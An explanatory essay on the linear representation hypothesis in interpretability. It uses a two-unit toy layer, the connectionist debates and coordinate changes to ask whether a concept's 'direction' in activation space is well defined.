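# Features as directions in activation space: is the idea well defined for distributed representations?

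## What does it mean to call a feature a direction?

In interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks, a *feature* is an internal item that stands for a concept, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the tense of a verb. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations. Researchers who work with this hypothesis look for a concept's direction. They estimate how strongly the concept is present from how far the activations extend along that direction, and they try to change the network's behaviour by pushing the activations further along it.

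Use of the term has grown quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Researchers agree less on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit among the things the word refers to. The loose sense above is still enough to state the difficulty that arises when a concept involves many units at once.

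### Units, vectors and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a *unit*, also called a neuron where a nonlinear function acts on each position separately. The whole list for one input, at one place in the network, is an *activation vector*. If the layer has *d* units, the activation vector is a point in a *d*-dimensional space with one axis per unit.

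Much of this work concerns the *residual stream* of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token embedding (the vector for the incoming word or word fragment) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear function of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

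A *direction* is a vector considered without its length, so (1,1) and (3,3) represent the same direction. A *basis* is a set of directions from which one can build every activation vector in exactly one way. The unit axes are one basis, and there are infinitely many others. A *subspace* is everything one can build from a given set of directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The *projection* of an activation vector onto a direction measures how far the vector extends along it. To compute it, one scales the direction to length one, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and adds the products. This calculation depends on a choice of *inner product*, the rule that defines lengths and angles. It uses the ordinary inner product, but the same space admits others.

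Researchers use linear probes and steering to apply these definitions in experiments. A *linear probe* estimates a concept's value as a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs and observing how the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include both ideas in their statement of the hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: adding a feature's direction influences the model's behaviour accordingly, and the projection onto that direction approximately measures the feature's strength.

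The best-known example comes from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if the space had a gender direction. How well this arithmetic works depends on the analogies tested. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

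### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

If each concept had its own unit, there would be no need to talk about directions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a *local* representation. In a *distributed* representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. One advantage is generalisation. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from the chimpanzee pattern, and the change partly carries over to gorillas because their pattern is similar.

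The other attraction is efficiency. Suppose each unit switches on whenever a point falls inside its own zone of radius *r*, and *n* such zones overlap at random in a *k*-dimensional space. As the point moves along a line, the set of active units changes each time the point crosses the edge of a zone, so the number of distinguishable positions grows in proportion to *n r*^(*k*−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times finer, even though each unit alone locates the point less precisely. This works only if few points are present at once, because many different arrangements of crowded points produce the same pattern.

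A similar problem arises in *superposition*, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial features and varied how rarely the features occurred. When features were frequent, a two-dimensional layer kept only the two most important of the five. It kept all five when they were rare, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, though it is the main motivation for sparse autoencoders, which are designed to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

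Rotating a local code also makes it distributed, as Olah (2023) briefly notes in *Distributed Representations*. Every concept then involves several units, but the geometry is unchanged. Olah calls this case trivial and sets it aside, but it is a good place to start asking what makes one direction *the* feature, because it involves no crowding or interference.

### A layer with two units

Take a layer with two units and two concepts. Sentiment *s* is +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one; tense *t* is +1 for past and −1 for present. Unit 1 holds *s* + *t* and unit 2 holds *s* − *t*. The activation vector is therefore

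(*s* + *t*, *s* − *t*) = *s*(1,1) + *t*(1,−1).

Only four states can occur:

| Sentence | *s* | *t* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was wonderful" | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| "The film is wonderful" | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| "The film was dreadful" | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| "The film is dreadful" | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Neither unit alone is enough to determine sentiment. If unit 1 is at 0, the sentence could be praise in the present tense or a complaint in the past tense, and unit 2 is ambiguous in the same way. But half the sum of the two units equals *s* in every row, and half the difference equals *t*.

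The vector (1,1) is a natural candidate for the sentiment feature, because changing a sentence from negative to positive while keeping its tense fixed moves the activation vector by 2(1,1), whatever the tense. We call (1,1) the *displacement direction* of sentiment. The weights (½, ½), which recover sentiment from the units, are its *readout direction*. The two point the same way in this layer, but they need not in general.

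### What makes (1,1) the sentiment feature?

We could also describe the same layer with two other numbers: *y*₁, half the sum of the units, and *y*₂, half their difference. This loses no information, since *y*₁ + *y*₂ gives back unit 1 and *y*₁ − *y*₂ gives back unit 2. But sentiment now lies along (1,0), so it has its own coordinate and the code that looked distributed looks local.

Any invertible change of basis preserves the information in the activations, and there are infinitely many such changes. The rest of the network can be adjusted to compensate. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) gives the example of applying a random invertible matrix *M* to a set of word embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow. The resulting model behaves identically, but its basis dimensions are totally different.

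One can also dispute the concepts without changing the coordinates. Someone could insist that the real features are *a* = *s* + *t* and *b* = *s* − *t*, one per unit, and that "sentiment" is merely the mixture (*a* + *b*)/2. The algebra works equally well either way. In an example of the same form from the superposition paper, "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while cat + car and cat − car seem to be mixtures of features. Most people will agree with that, but it is hard to say what that agreement is based on. An earlier note by Olah, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the task to reverse engineering a computer program, where one has to work out how to divide the memory into variables before asking what any variable means. Olah wants a definition of "feature" that separates a car detector from an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats,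 but admits that a satisfying one is surprisingly hard to find.

A wrong choice of basis can also produce a wrong finding. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with two hidden units that computes "*p* and *q*" without error. Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees. To test whether unit 1 holds *p*, one runs the network on (1,1), where *p* is true, and copies the value of unit 1 into a run on (0,1), where *p* is false and *q* is true. If unit 1 held *p*, the output should switch to true. The copy raises unit 1 from −0.34 to 0.60, which is too little to push the output over its threshold, so the output stays false. If the hidden pair is first rotated back by 20 degrees, every such swap comes out right. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the first result, which suggested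 that the network has no separate variable for *p*, was spurious because "the choice of basis was arbitrary".

(It is less arbitrary in some layers than in others. A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately gives the unit axes a special role, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that they are special in practice even in the residual stream, where theory gives them no such role.)

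### Four things "well defined" could require

Asking whether the sentiment direction is well defined could mean asking whether such a direction exists, whether it is unique, whether it depends on how we write the network down, or whether the network uses it. An experiment can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

*Existence* is already a substantive claim, because a layer can encode a concept without having a direction for it. In the two-unit layer, the activations completely determine a third concept, whether *s* and *t* have the same sign. The signs agree in the states (2,0) and (−2,0) and differ in (0,2) and (0,−2). Yet no weighted sum of the units, even with a constant added, separates the two pairs, because both have the same midpoint.

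In real networks, too, whether a feature appears linear can depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has no definite meaning until one specifies the model, the location within it, the feature and the dataset. They then count a feature as linearly represented if some weighted sum of the model's activations at that location, plus an offset, predicts the feature's value with an expected error below a stated tolerance. This definition also makes the hypothesis refutable. The strong version, that *all* features are directions, already has counterexamples, such as days of the week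 laid out on a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that *some* features are directions, because its defender can always say that the feature in question is not one of them.

*Uniqueness* depends on what the probe must output and which inputs it is tested on. If it must return exactly +1 or −1 for sentiment in all four states, the weights (½, ½) are the only solution. But accuracy, the usual score for a probe, depends only on the sign of the output, so any two positive weights work. For example, (1, 0.1) and (1, 1) both classify all four sentences correctly. Now suppose the dataset contains only praise in the past tense and complaints in the present. Unit 2 is then always 0, so its weight can be anything, and unit 1 alone predicts sentiment without error. A researcher with only that dataset could mistakenly report unit 1 as a sentiment neuron and would be unable to detect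 the mistake.

The change from (1,1) to (1,0) does not rule out *independence of notation*, because it changes the direction's coordinates and not the direction itself, just as redrawing the grid on a map changes a town's coordinates without moving the town. But some familiar statements about directions do depend on the coordinates. The sentiment and tense directions, (1,1) and (1,−1), are at right angles. If we keep unit 1 and replace unit 2 with the sum of both units, which is again invertible, the same two directions become (1,2) and (1,0), which are not at right angles. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists orthogonality between different features as one of several increasingly strong properties that "represented by a direction" might include, but including it makes the claim depend on an inner product.

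The remaining question is whether the network uses the direction. Suppose the next layer takes only the difference of the two units, because the task needs only tense. A probe will still recover sentiment perfectly, but adding any multiple of (1,1) changes nothing downstream, since the two contributions cancel. For this reason, Lee and colleagues separate the *formation* of a representation from its *use*. Probes give evidence about formation, but one has to intervene to learn about use. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) raises the same objection to research that studies intermediate activations by themselves. Two groups of inputs can be linearly separable inside a network without the difference reaching the output.

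An example from Olah suggests that being able to read a concept from a network's activations is not enough to show that the network has a feature for it, even before one considers downstream computation. In his example, every combination of colour and shape has its own unit, with one for red circles, another for red squares and so on. A linear probe can recover "red" by adding up the right units, but he doubts that the code has a "red" feature at all. On one view, the direction must also play a role in the computation. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a direction gets its interpretation from how training made the model use it for prediction. Barez and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition, under which a feature must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it.

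However, defining a feature by how the model uses a direction does not guarantee that the direction is unique. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers language models towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues accept this result but warn against calling the direction *the* representation of refusal, because the model may encode refusal across several layers and components, and other structures may play an equal causal role.

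## When does a pattern across many units represent a concept?

Cognitive scientists and philosophers argued about distributed representations long before anyone looked for directions in language models. They were debating *connectionist* models of the mind, which are networks of simple units with weighted connections, where a thought is a pattern of activity. Some held that such a pattern has parts, much as a sentence has words, while others held that the parts exist only in the theorist's description. The candidate sentiment feature of the two-unit layer, (1,1), is an example of the kind of part they disagreed about.

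*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, separates the *content* of a representation, which is the thing represented, from its *vehicle*, which is whatever inside the system does the representing. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. Interpretability papers use "feature" for both, which tends to obscure what the argument was about. They describe weights that connect features, which must be vehicles, and neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are contents. In the two-unit layer, positive sentiment is the content and (1,1) is a proposed vehicle. Almost everybody agrees that the layer has information about sentiment, but it is an open question whether that vehicle is really there.

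### Units and patterns as two descriptions of one network

In a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Paul Smolensky proposed that one can describe a network's state by listing either the activity of each unit or the strength of each of several patterns. A change of basis converts one list into the other. For example, the state for "The film was wonderful" is (2,0) in unit activities and (1,1) in pattern strengths, where the patterns are sentiment and tense.

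This extends to the way the state changes. Suppose the next state is a linear function of the present one, *u*′ = *Wu*, and put the patterns into the columns of a matrix *B*, so that *u* = *Bp*, where *p* lists the strengths. Then

*p*′ = (*B*⁻¹*WB*)*p*.

The law for patterns has the same form as the law for units, but with different weights. We therefore can't tell from a purely linear network's behaviour which of the two descriptions lists the units.

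The equivalence breaks when each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own activity. Suppose both units of our layer set negative values to zero and leave other values alone, as many networks do:

| Sentence | Units before | Units after | New *s* | New *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, past | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Praise, present | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Complaint, past | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
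| Complaint, present | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Each unit's new value depends only on its own old value, but a pattern's new value can also depend on other patterns. Tense is preserved in praise but lost in complaints, so we cannot work out the new tense without knowing the old sentiment. We can still write down a law for the patterns, but it has a different form from the law for the units.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that consciously accessible concepts correspond to patterns over large numbers of units. He called the level of units "subconceptual" because a unit's activity usually corresponds to something finer than a concept we would name. On this view, descriptions at the level of concepts are approximations, and Smolensky intended his theory to show when they are good ones.

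### Are the parts of a vector real parts?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that mental representations need sentence-like structure. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system of symbols explains this easily because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. Smolensky answered that vectors can have structure too. His method assigns a vector to each role (lover, beloved) and each filler (John, Mary), multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector, and adds the products.

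Fodor and McLaughlin (*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, 1991, first published in 1990) replied that the vectors that add up to a network's state are not parts of it in the sense that matters. The word "John" is on the page whenever someone writes "John loves Mary", and a process can respond to it. But when a network's state is a sum of vectors, only the activities of the units are present. The same state is also the sum of endlessly many other sets of vectors, and nothing in the state singles out one set.

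The two-unit layer shows how strong this is. The state for "The film was wonderful" is

(2,0) = (1,1) + (1,−1) = 2(1,0) + 0(0,1) = (3,1) + (−1,−1).

On the first reading, the state is "positive" plus "past". On the second, it is a single item, past praise, because unit 1 separates past praise from present complaints and unit 2 separates present praise from past complaints. The third reading has no obvious meaning, but its arithmetic is equally valid. Saying that (2,0) contains (1,1) seems no more justified than saying that 6 contains 4 because 4 + 2 = 6.

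The connectionists had two main replies. Smolensky pointed out that if the role vectors are fixed and linearly independent, the fillers can be recovered exactly. He conceded that the units cause the network's behavior, but held that the constituents still explain regularities in it. Tim van Gelder questioned the demand for separate parts. A written sentence physically contains its parts, but he thought a whole could also have structure if a general and reliable process leads from the parts to the whole and back again. In a 1991 survey of what "distributed" means, he also argued that a representation is essentially distributed when several items share all of the same units. If he is right, a distributed code cannot have a separate portion of the state that belongs to "positive".

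I think both replies show that vectors can have parts, but not which parts they have. Half the sum of the units recovers sentiment reliably, but unit 1 alone recovers the contrast between past praise and present complaints just as reliably. Neither reply settles which decomposition is right, because van Gelder's condition holds in every basis and Smolensky's decomposition is unique only after somebody has chosen the roles. *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, by Eric Lormand, holds that in the wider dispute Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and David Chalmers.

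However, Fodor and McLaughlin's objection applies to one vector at a time, and we have four. Changing *s* while holding *t* fixed always leads from one of the four states to another. Changing unit 1 alone does not. For example, "The film is wonderful" is (0,2), and setting unit 1 to 2, its value for past praise, gives (2,2). That is a sentiment of 2 and a tense of 0, which no sentence produces. This is a reason to prefer the description in terms of sentiment and tense. But the description in terms of units is sparser, because exactly one unit is active in every state, whereas both patterns always are. Which description we prefer therefore depends on whether we value independent variation or sparsity more.

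The later layers can help decide whether a pattern across units represents a concept. Suppose one output depends on half the sum of two units' activations and another on half their difference. Fodor and McLaughlin could still correctly insist that the connections run from individual units. But moving the state along (1,−1) leaves the first output unchanged, and that is a fact about the network, not about how we choose to describe it. This does not identify a unique pattern for the first output, however, because raising unit 1 by 2 changes that output exactly as much as raising both units by 1.

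The pattern for a concept can also depend on its context, as an example from Smolensky shows. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it appears in a cup, a brown liquid with curved sides touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee leaves a different pattern. Smolensky concluded that there is a family of similar coffee patterns rather than one. In the two-unit layer, the displacement for sentiment is 2(1,1) in both tenses because we built it that way, but a trained network is not guaranteed to have the same displacement in different contexts.

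### Information, use and error

A more recent approach sets conditions that a pattern must meet to count as representing something. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three in 2023, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) paraphrase in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A pattern of activations *h*(*x*) represents a property *Z* only if it carries information about *Z*, later parts of the model use that information, and the pattern can misrepresent *Z*.

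Mutual information, *I*(*h*(*x*); *Z*), measures how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. Carrying information about the property is the easiest condition to meet. The pixels of a photograph carry plenty of information about whether it shows a dog, but we do not usually say the camera represents dogs. Any invertible change of coordinates also leaves the mutual information of the whole vector unchanged, so this measure gives no reason to prefer one basis over another.

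When applied to a single direction, the measure does discriminate, but only relative to a concept. If the four sentence types are equally common, half the sum of the units, which is the readout along (1,1), gives the full one bit about sentiment and nothing about tense, while unit 1 gives half a bit about each. But unit 1 is better for the concept "past praise", because it always determines whether a sentence is past praise and half the sum does not. We can therefore use the measure to assess how well a direction represents a given concept, but not to decide which concepts to ask about.

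Activations can contain information that the model does not use, as we saw with a next layer that takes only tense and ignores sentiment. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) describes a case in which the unused information comes from a regularity in the data. A model receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs some function of them, say 3*x* + 2*y*. In the data the pairs always fall on a complicated curve, but the model's computation makes no use of this. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, and could label its segments and train an accurate probe for the position along it. Yet if we feed the model a pair that lies off the curve, it still outputs 3*x* + 2*y*. Chughtai and Bushnaq call such regularities features of the activations, as opposed to features of the model, and they expect them to be common because real data contain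 far more regularities than a finite model can exploit.

The gap can also occur within a computation that the model does perform. In another of their examples, ten units each compute a function of the form ReLU(*ax* + *b*), which is zero below some threshold and rises in a straight line above it, and the next weights add these up to approximate *x*². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space affects the output, and the activations alone give no reason to single it out from the nine directions at right angles to it. A commenter who tried the example found that one can recover the right direction from the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each unit. But gradients depend on the later computation, so this result fits Chughtai and Bushnaq's claim that one needs information about that computation.

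Their third example is close to our two-unit layer. Objects are red or blue, and square or circular, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four dictionary elements will tend to learn "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", because then only one element is active at a time rather than two. (In the two-unit layer it would similarly tend to learn the unit axes, with one element for each end of each axis.) One commenter noted that sparse autoencoders can sometimes find groups of elements that work in combination, and Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they do not always learn the composed features. If three features are active at once in each of two sets, a dictionary of combinations needs nine active elements and a factored one needs only six, so a well-tuned autoencoder will learn the factored one. But the sparser dictionary does not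 necessarily contain the features that the model uses.

Another reader was less worried, because if we know how "red square" and "red circle" affect the output, we know how "red" does, so the composed description is accurate and merely divides things up differently. The reply was that the same argument would justify using the raw neurons, which describe the activations exactly, and that the whole task is to work out the model's own variables from its later computation. I mostly agree with the reply, because the two descriptions differ on new cases. If the model has a variable for colour, we have some reason to expect it to treat a red triangle as red, but a list of four known combinations gives us no such reason. The list is enough if we only want to check those four cases.

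Several commenters suggested intervening on a candidate feature and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq thought this gives some evidence, but asked how one would tell the model's true feature from another direction close to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the evidence narrows the candidates to a class whose members we cannot tell apart with our experiments. They compare this to a magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

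The argument from unused structure seems correct to me, but narrower than its title suggests. It shows that the activations of one layer alone do not determine which of their regularities the model uses, but not that such regularities are usually misleading. When a commenter asked, Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no conclusive argument for the stronger claim.

The last condition, the possibility of error, requires a standard other than correlation. Suppose that on reading "The film was hardly wonderful" the layer produces (2,0), and the network labels the sentence as praise. We want to call this a mistake about sentiment. But if a pattern's content is whatever reliably goes along with it, then (2,0) stands for "praise, or a complaint containing the word *wonderful*", and the network has made no mistake. The standard could instead be something like the task the network was trained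 for or the way later layers treat the pattern. We can get part of the evidence by replacing a complaint's activations with those of praise and checking whether the network responds as it would to praise.

We can't use these conditions alone to choose between sentiment and the contrast that unit 1 tracks. Both pass the test of information, a representation of either can be wrong about a sentence, and whether each passes the test of use depends on the rest of the network. The conditions test whether a proposed pairing of vehicle and content is sound, and more than one pairing can be.

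### Six working definitions of a feature

Researchers rarely state conditions like these when they use the word "feature". They rely on a few working definitions, only some of which require a single correct way to divide up the activations.

| A feature is ... | Vehicle or content? | Does it presuppose a unique decomposition? |
|---|---|---|
| a property of the input | content | No. "Dog" and "greyhound" can both be features |
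| a primitive of the network's computation | vehicle | Yes, if there is to be one correct list |
| a property to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron | content, picked out by a vehicle | Yes. Large networks must agree on the list |
| a linear direction or subspace | vehicle | No. Every direction qualifies |
| an element of a learned dictionary | vehicle | No, unless one claims that the dictionary was there to be found |
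| a node in the simplest causal graph of the model | vehicle | Yes. One graph must be simplest |

The purely geometric definition is the safest. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace and treat whether it means anything as a separate, empirical question. "Features are directions" is then close to true by definition, and all the difficulty lies in the claim that a particular direction is the *sentiment* feature. The dictionary definition is similar. A training run always produces some elements, but whether another run would produce the same ones is an empirical question.

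"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This gives a reason to exclude mixtures such as cat + car, since presumably no network would dedicate a neuron to them. But the definition refers to networks other than the one under study. A small network could divide its inputs differently from larger ones, and then the definition would list features that the small network does not have.

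Ayonrinde and Jaburi are the most committed to the view that this question has a correct answer. They compare features to subatomic particles, which we can't see but posit to explain what we can. They also hold that a trained network contains a unique, idealised explanation of its own behaviour. In their view, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's.

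Chughtai and Bushnaq propose a more concrete criterion. They make each feature a node, draw an edge wherever one node helps to compute another, and choose the decomposition that gives the whole model the simplest graph, meaning the one with the fewest edges. In the two-unit layer, if the outputs are sentiment and tense, the description in terms of *s* and *t* needs two edges and the description in terms of units needs four, so *s* and *t* give the simpler graph. If the outputs are instead a detector for past praise, which responds when unit 1 is positive, and one for present praise, which responds when unit 2 is positive, the units need two edges and *s* and *t* need four. If the network has all four outputs, each description needs six edges, and the rule can't be used to choose between them. Such exact ties may be rare in large models, but this small example shows that the simplest graph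 need not be unique.

### The strong feature hypothesis

If every network had one complete list of features, most of these definitions would agree in practice. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the idea that such a list exists the strong feature hypothesis and argues against it in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He breaks it into two assumptions. The first, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that everything the network computes with is a direction. Smith calls these directions "atoms" to distinguish them from concepts. The second, *monosemanticity*, is that each atom has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both hold, a large enough catalogue of atoms completely describes the model, and one could check the model for safety by going through the entries.

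Smith accepts that many concepts have directions, but argues that a growing number of examples does not support a claim about all concepts. Part of his case is that it is unclear what counts as a simple concept, since "dog" could be simple or a compound of breeds. A wider dictionary can always divide concepts further. With three colours and three shapes, it may store nine combinations where the model has six values. In the limit, it can store one atom per training example, which memorises the data without explaining it.

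He also doubts that every useful variable has a meaning of the required kind. A program with a loop needs a counter, and the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. If a network has such a variable, we can understand it only by understanding the procedure that uses it. A variable's meaning can also vary across inputs. In a study of how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found atoms that marked whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these atoms seemed to have a narrower role on the examples that activated them most.

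Smith's deepest objection is that a system can behave as though it has some piece of knowledge although no part of it stands for that knowledge. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he calls such representations *tacit*, as opposed to explicit ones such as a cell in a spreadsheet. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. Some variable presumably records the choice, but nothing in the system may record the reason. Smith does not expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model, but he argues that competent behaviour does not guarantee a separate feature for each thing the behaviour seems to require.

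Readers of the essay mostly agreed, but some asked what could count as evidence. One noted that current techniques cannot separate "some features are not directions" from "all features are directions, but people cannot interpret some of them". Smith answered that a structure which clearly does algorithmic work and does not break down into one-dimensional directions would count against the hypothesis, and he pointed to known multi-dimensional features. He admitted that a vaguer definition of "feature" could always rescue it. Another commenter offered a positive reason to expect directions. Where a network has to make a decision, there is a boundary between the two outcomes, and a direction perpendicular to it. Smith thought that arguments of this sort make directions plausible, but that only experiments can show how far they extend. (The argument also needs the boundary to be flat, and "perpendicular"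 needs an inner product.)

In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He now thinks the version with monosemanticity was always fatally flawed, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He finds it more defensible to claim that atoms are the model's main internal format and leave their meaning open, though he doubts this too. He still thinks sparse autoencoders are useful for exploration and approximation.

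None of this counts against (1,1) in particular, since a network can have a sentiment direction without having a direction for everything. But we cannot define the sentiment feature as whatever appears under "sentiment" in the model's complete list of features, because there may be no such list.

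## Does the direction stay the same under a change of coordinates?

If sentiment has a direction, that direction should be a property of the network, not just of how the network is written down. We can check this by rewriting the two-unit layer so that every output stays the same and seeing what happens to (1,1).

### The two-unit layer, rewritten

Call the activations of the two units *h*₁ and *h*₂, and replace the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) with (*h*₁ + *h*₂, *h*₂). A transformation of this kind, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height, is a *shear*. Suppose the next layer computes *ah*₁ + *bh*₂. If we change its weights from (*a*, *b*) to (*a*, *b* − *a*), it computes

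*a*(*h*₁ + *h*₂) + (*b* − *a*)*h*₂ = *ah*₁ + *bh*₂,

which is the same number as before. No output changes, however many such sums the next layer takes.

Since *h*₁ = *s* + *t* and *h*₂ = *s* − *t*, the new activation vector is

(2*s*, *s* − *t*) = *s*(2,1) + *t*(0,−1).

The displacement directions of sentiment and tense were (1,1) and (1,−1), and they are now (2,1) and (0,−1). The cosine of the angle between them was 0 and is now −1/√5, or −0.447, which means an angle of about 117 degrees instead of 90. Distances change as well:

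| Sentence | Original | Rewritten | Distance from past praise, original | Distance from past praise, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, past | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Praise, present | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Complaint, past | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| Complaint, present | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In the original layer, the state farthest from past-tense praise is the present-tense complaint, which differs from it in both sentiment and tense. In the rewritten layer, the farthest state is the past-tense complaint, which differs only in sentiment. Measuring difference in meaning by distance would therefore lead to opposite conclusions from two networks that behave identically.

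Other facts survive the change of coordinates. Going from a complaint to praise moves the activations by (4,2) in both tenses, so sentiment still has a single displacement direction, and it still differs from the direction for tense. More generally, an invertible linear map sends lines to lines and planes to planes, and it preserves the dimension of every subspace. If two subspaces meet in a line, their images do too. The change of coordinates therefore preserves the fact that sentiment has its own direction, but not the orthogonality of sentiment and tense.

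The difference matters for interventions. Adding (1,1) in the original layer or (2,1) in the rewritten one raises sentiment by 1 and leaves tense unchanged, so steering works the same way in both. Researchers also remove concepts by *directional ablation*, which subtracts from each activation vector its projection onto the concept's direction. In the original layer, this sets sentiment to exactly 0 in all four states. In the rewritten layer, it moves past praise from (2,0) to (0.4,−0.8), which still has a sentiment of 0.2, and leaves present praise with a sentiment of −0.2. The direction is the same, but projection also depends on right angles, which the shear does not preserve.

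Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did the same thing to trained image classifiers, multiplying the hidden activations by an invertible matrix and the classifier's weights by its inverse. The predictions agreed on every input, but the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.133 on average in a small network that reads handwritten digits, and by 0.050 in a convolutional network trained on photographs. Each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72. Cain describes this as about 28% of neighbours changing, which is too high. The overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists, so 0.72 means that more than eight of the ten stayed the same.

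Cain concludes from this algebra that only quantities unchanged by every invertible linear map belong to the representation. This is right where activations go directly into a linear layer, as in his experiments. Most places in a network allow fewer of these maps, and we need a way to describe how much more restrictive they are.

### Affine maps, similarities and isometries

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a direction is incomplete until it specifies which transformed versions count as the same representation. They specify this with a *group*, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. Three groups cover most of what researchers do. In the table, each group after the first is contained in the one above it and preserves more structure.

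| Group | Transformation of *h* | Example | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | *Ah* + *b*, with any invertible *A* | The shear above | Lines, parallels, subspaces, their dimensions and intersections |
| Similarity | *cQh* + *b*, with *Q* a rotation or reflection and *c* > 0 | Half the sum and half the difference of the two units | Also angles between displacements, and the order of distances |
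| Isometry | *Qh* + *b* | A rotation by 20 degrees | Also lengths and distances |

The middle row includes the coordinates from the start, half the sum and half the difference, which made the sentiment code look local. They shrink all lengths by a factor of √2 and keep sentiment and tense at right angles. The bottom row includes the hidden layer that Geiger and colleagues had to rotate back by 20 degrees.

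Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the largest group of transformations that preserves them. Any affine map preserves a direction computed as the difference between two groups' average activations, because computing it requires no inner product. Only similarities preserve the leading principal component, the direction of greatest variance, because a shear can give another direction the greatest variance. The reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder minimises is a squared distance, so only isometries preserve it in general. An autoencoder trained on sheared activations may therefore learn a different dictionary rather than the old one in new coordinates.

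An analysis can also change groups halfway through without anyone noticing. In the work on refusal mentioned earlier, the researchers computed one vector as a difference of averages and used it in two ways. When they added it to the activations, its length mattered. When they ablated refusal, they first scaled the vector to length one, so only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked, and the result became known as a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues do not dispute either experiment, but note that the joint conclusion assumes more than each experiment does. Steering strengths have a similar problem. Some methods normalise their vectors and others do not, so a coefficient of 2 can mean pushes of quite different sizes.

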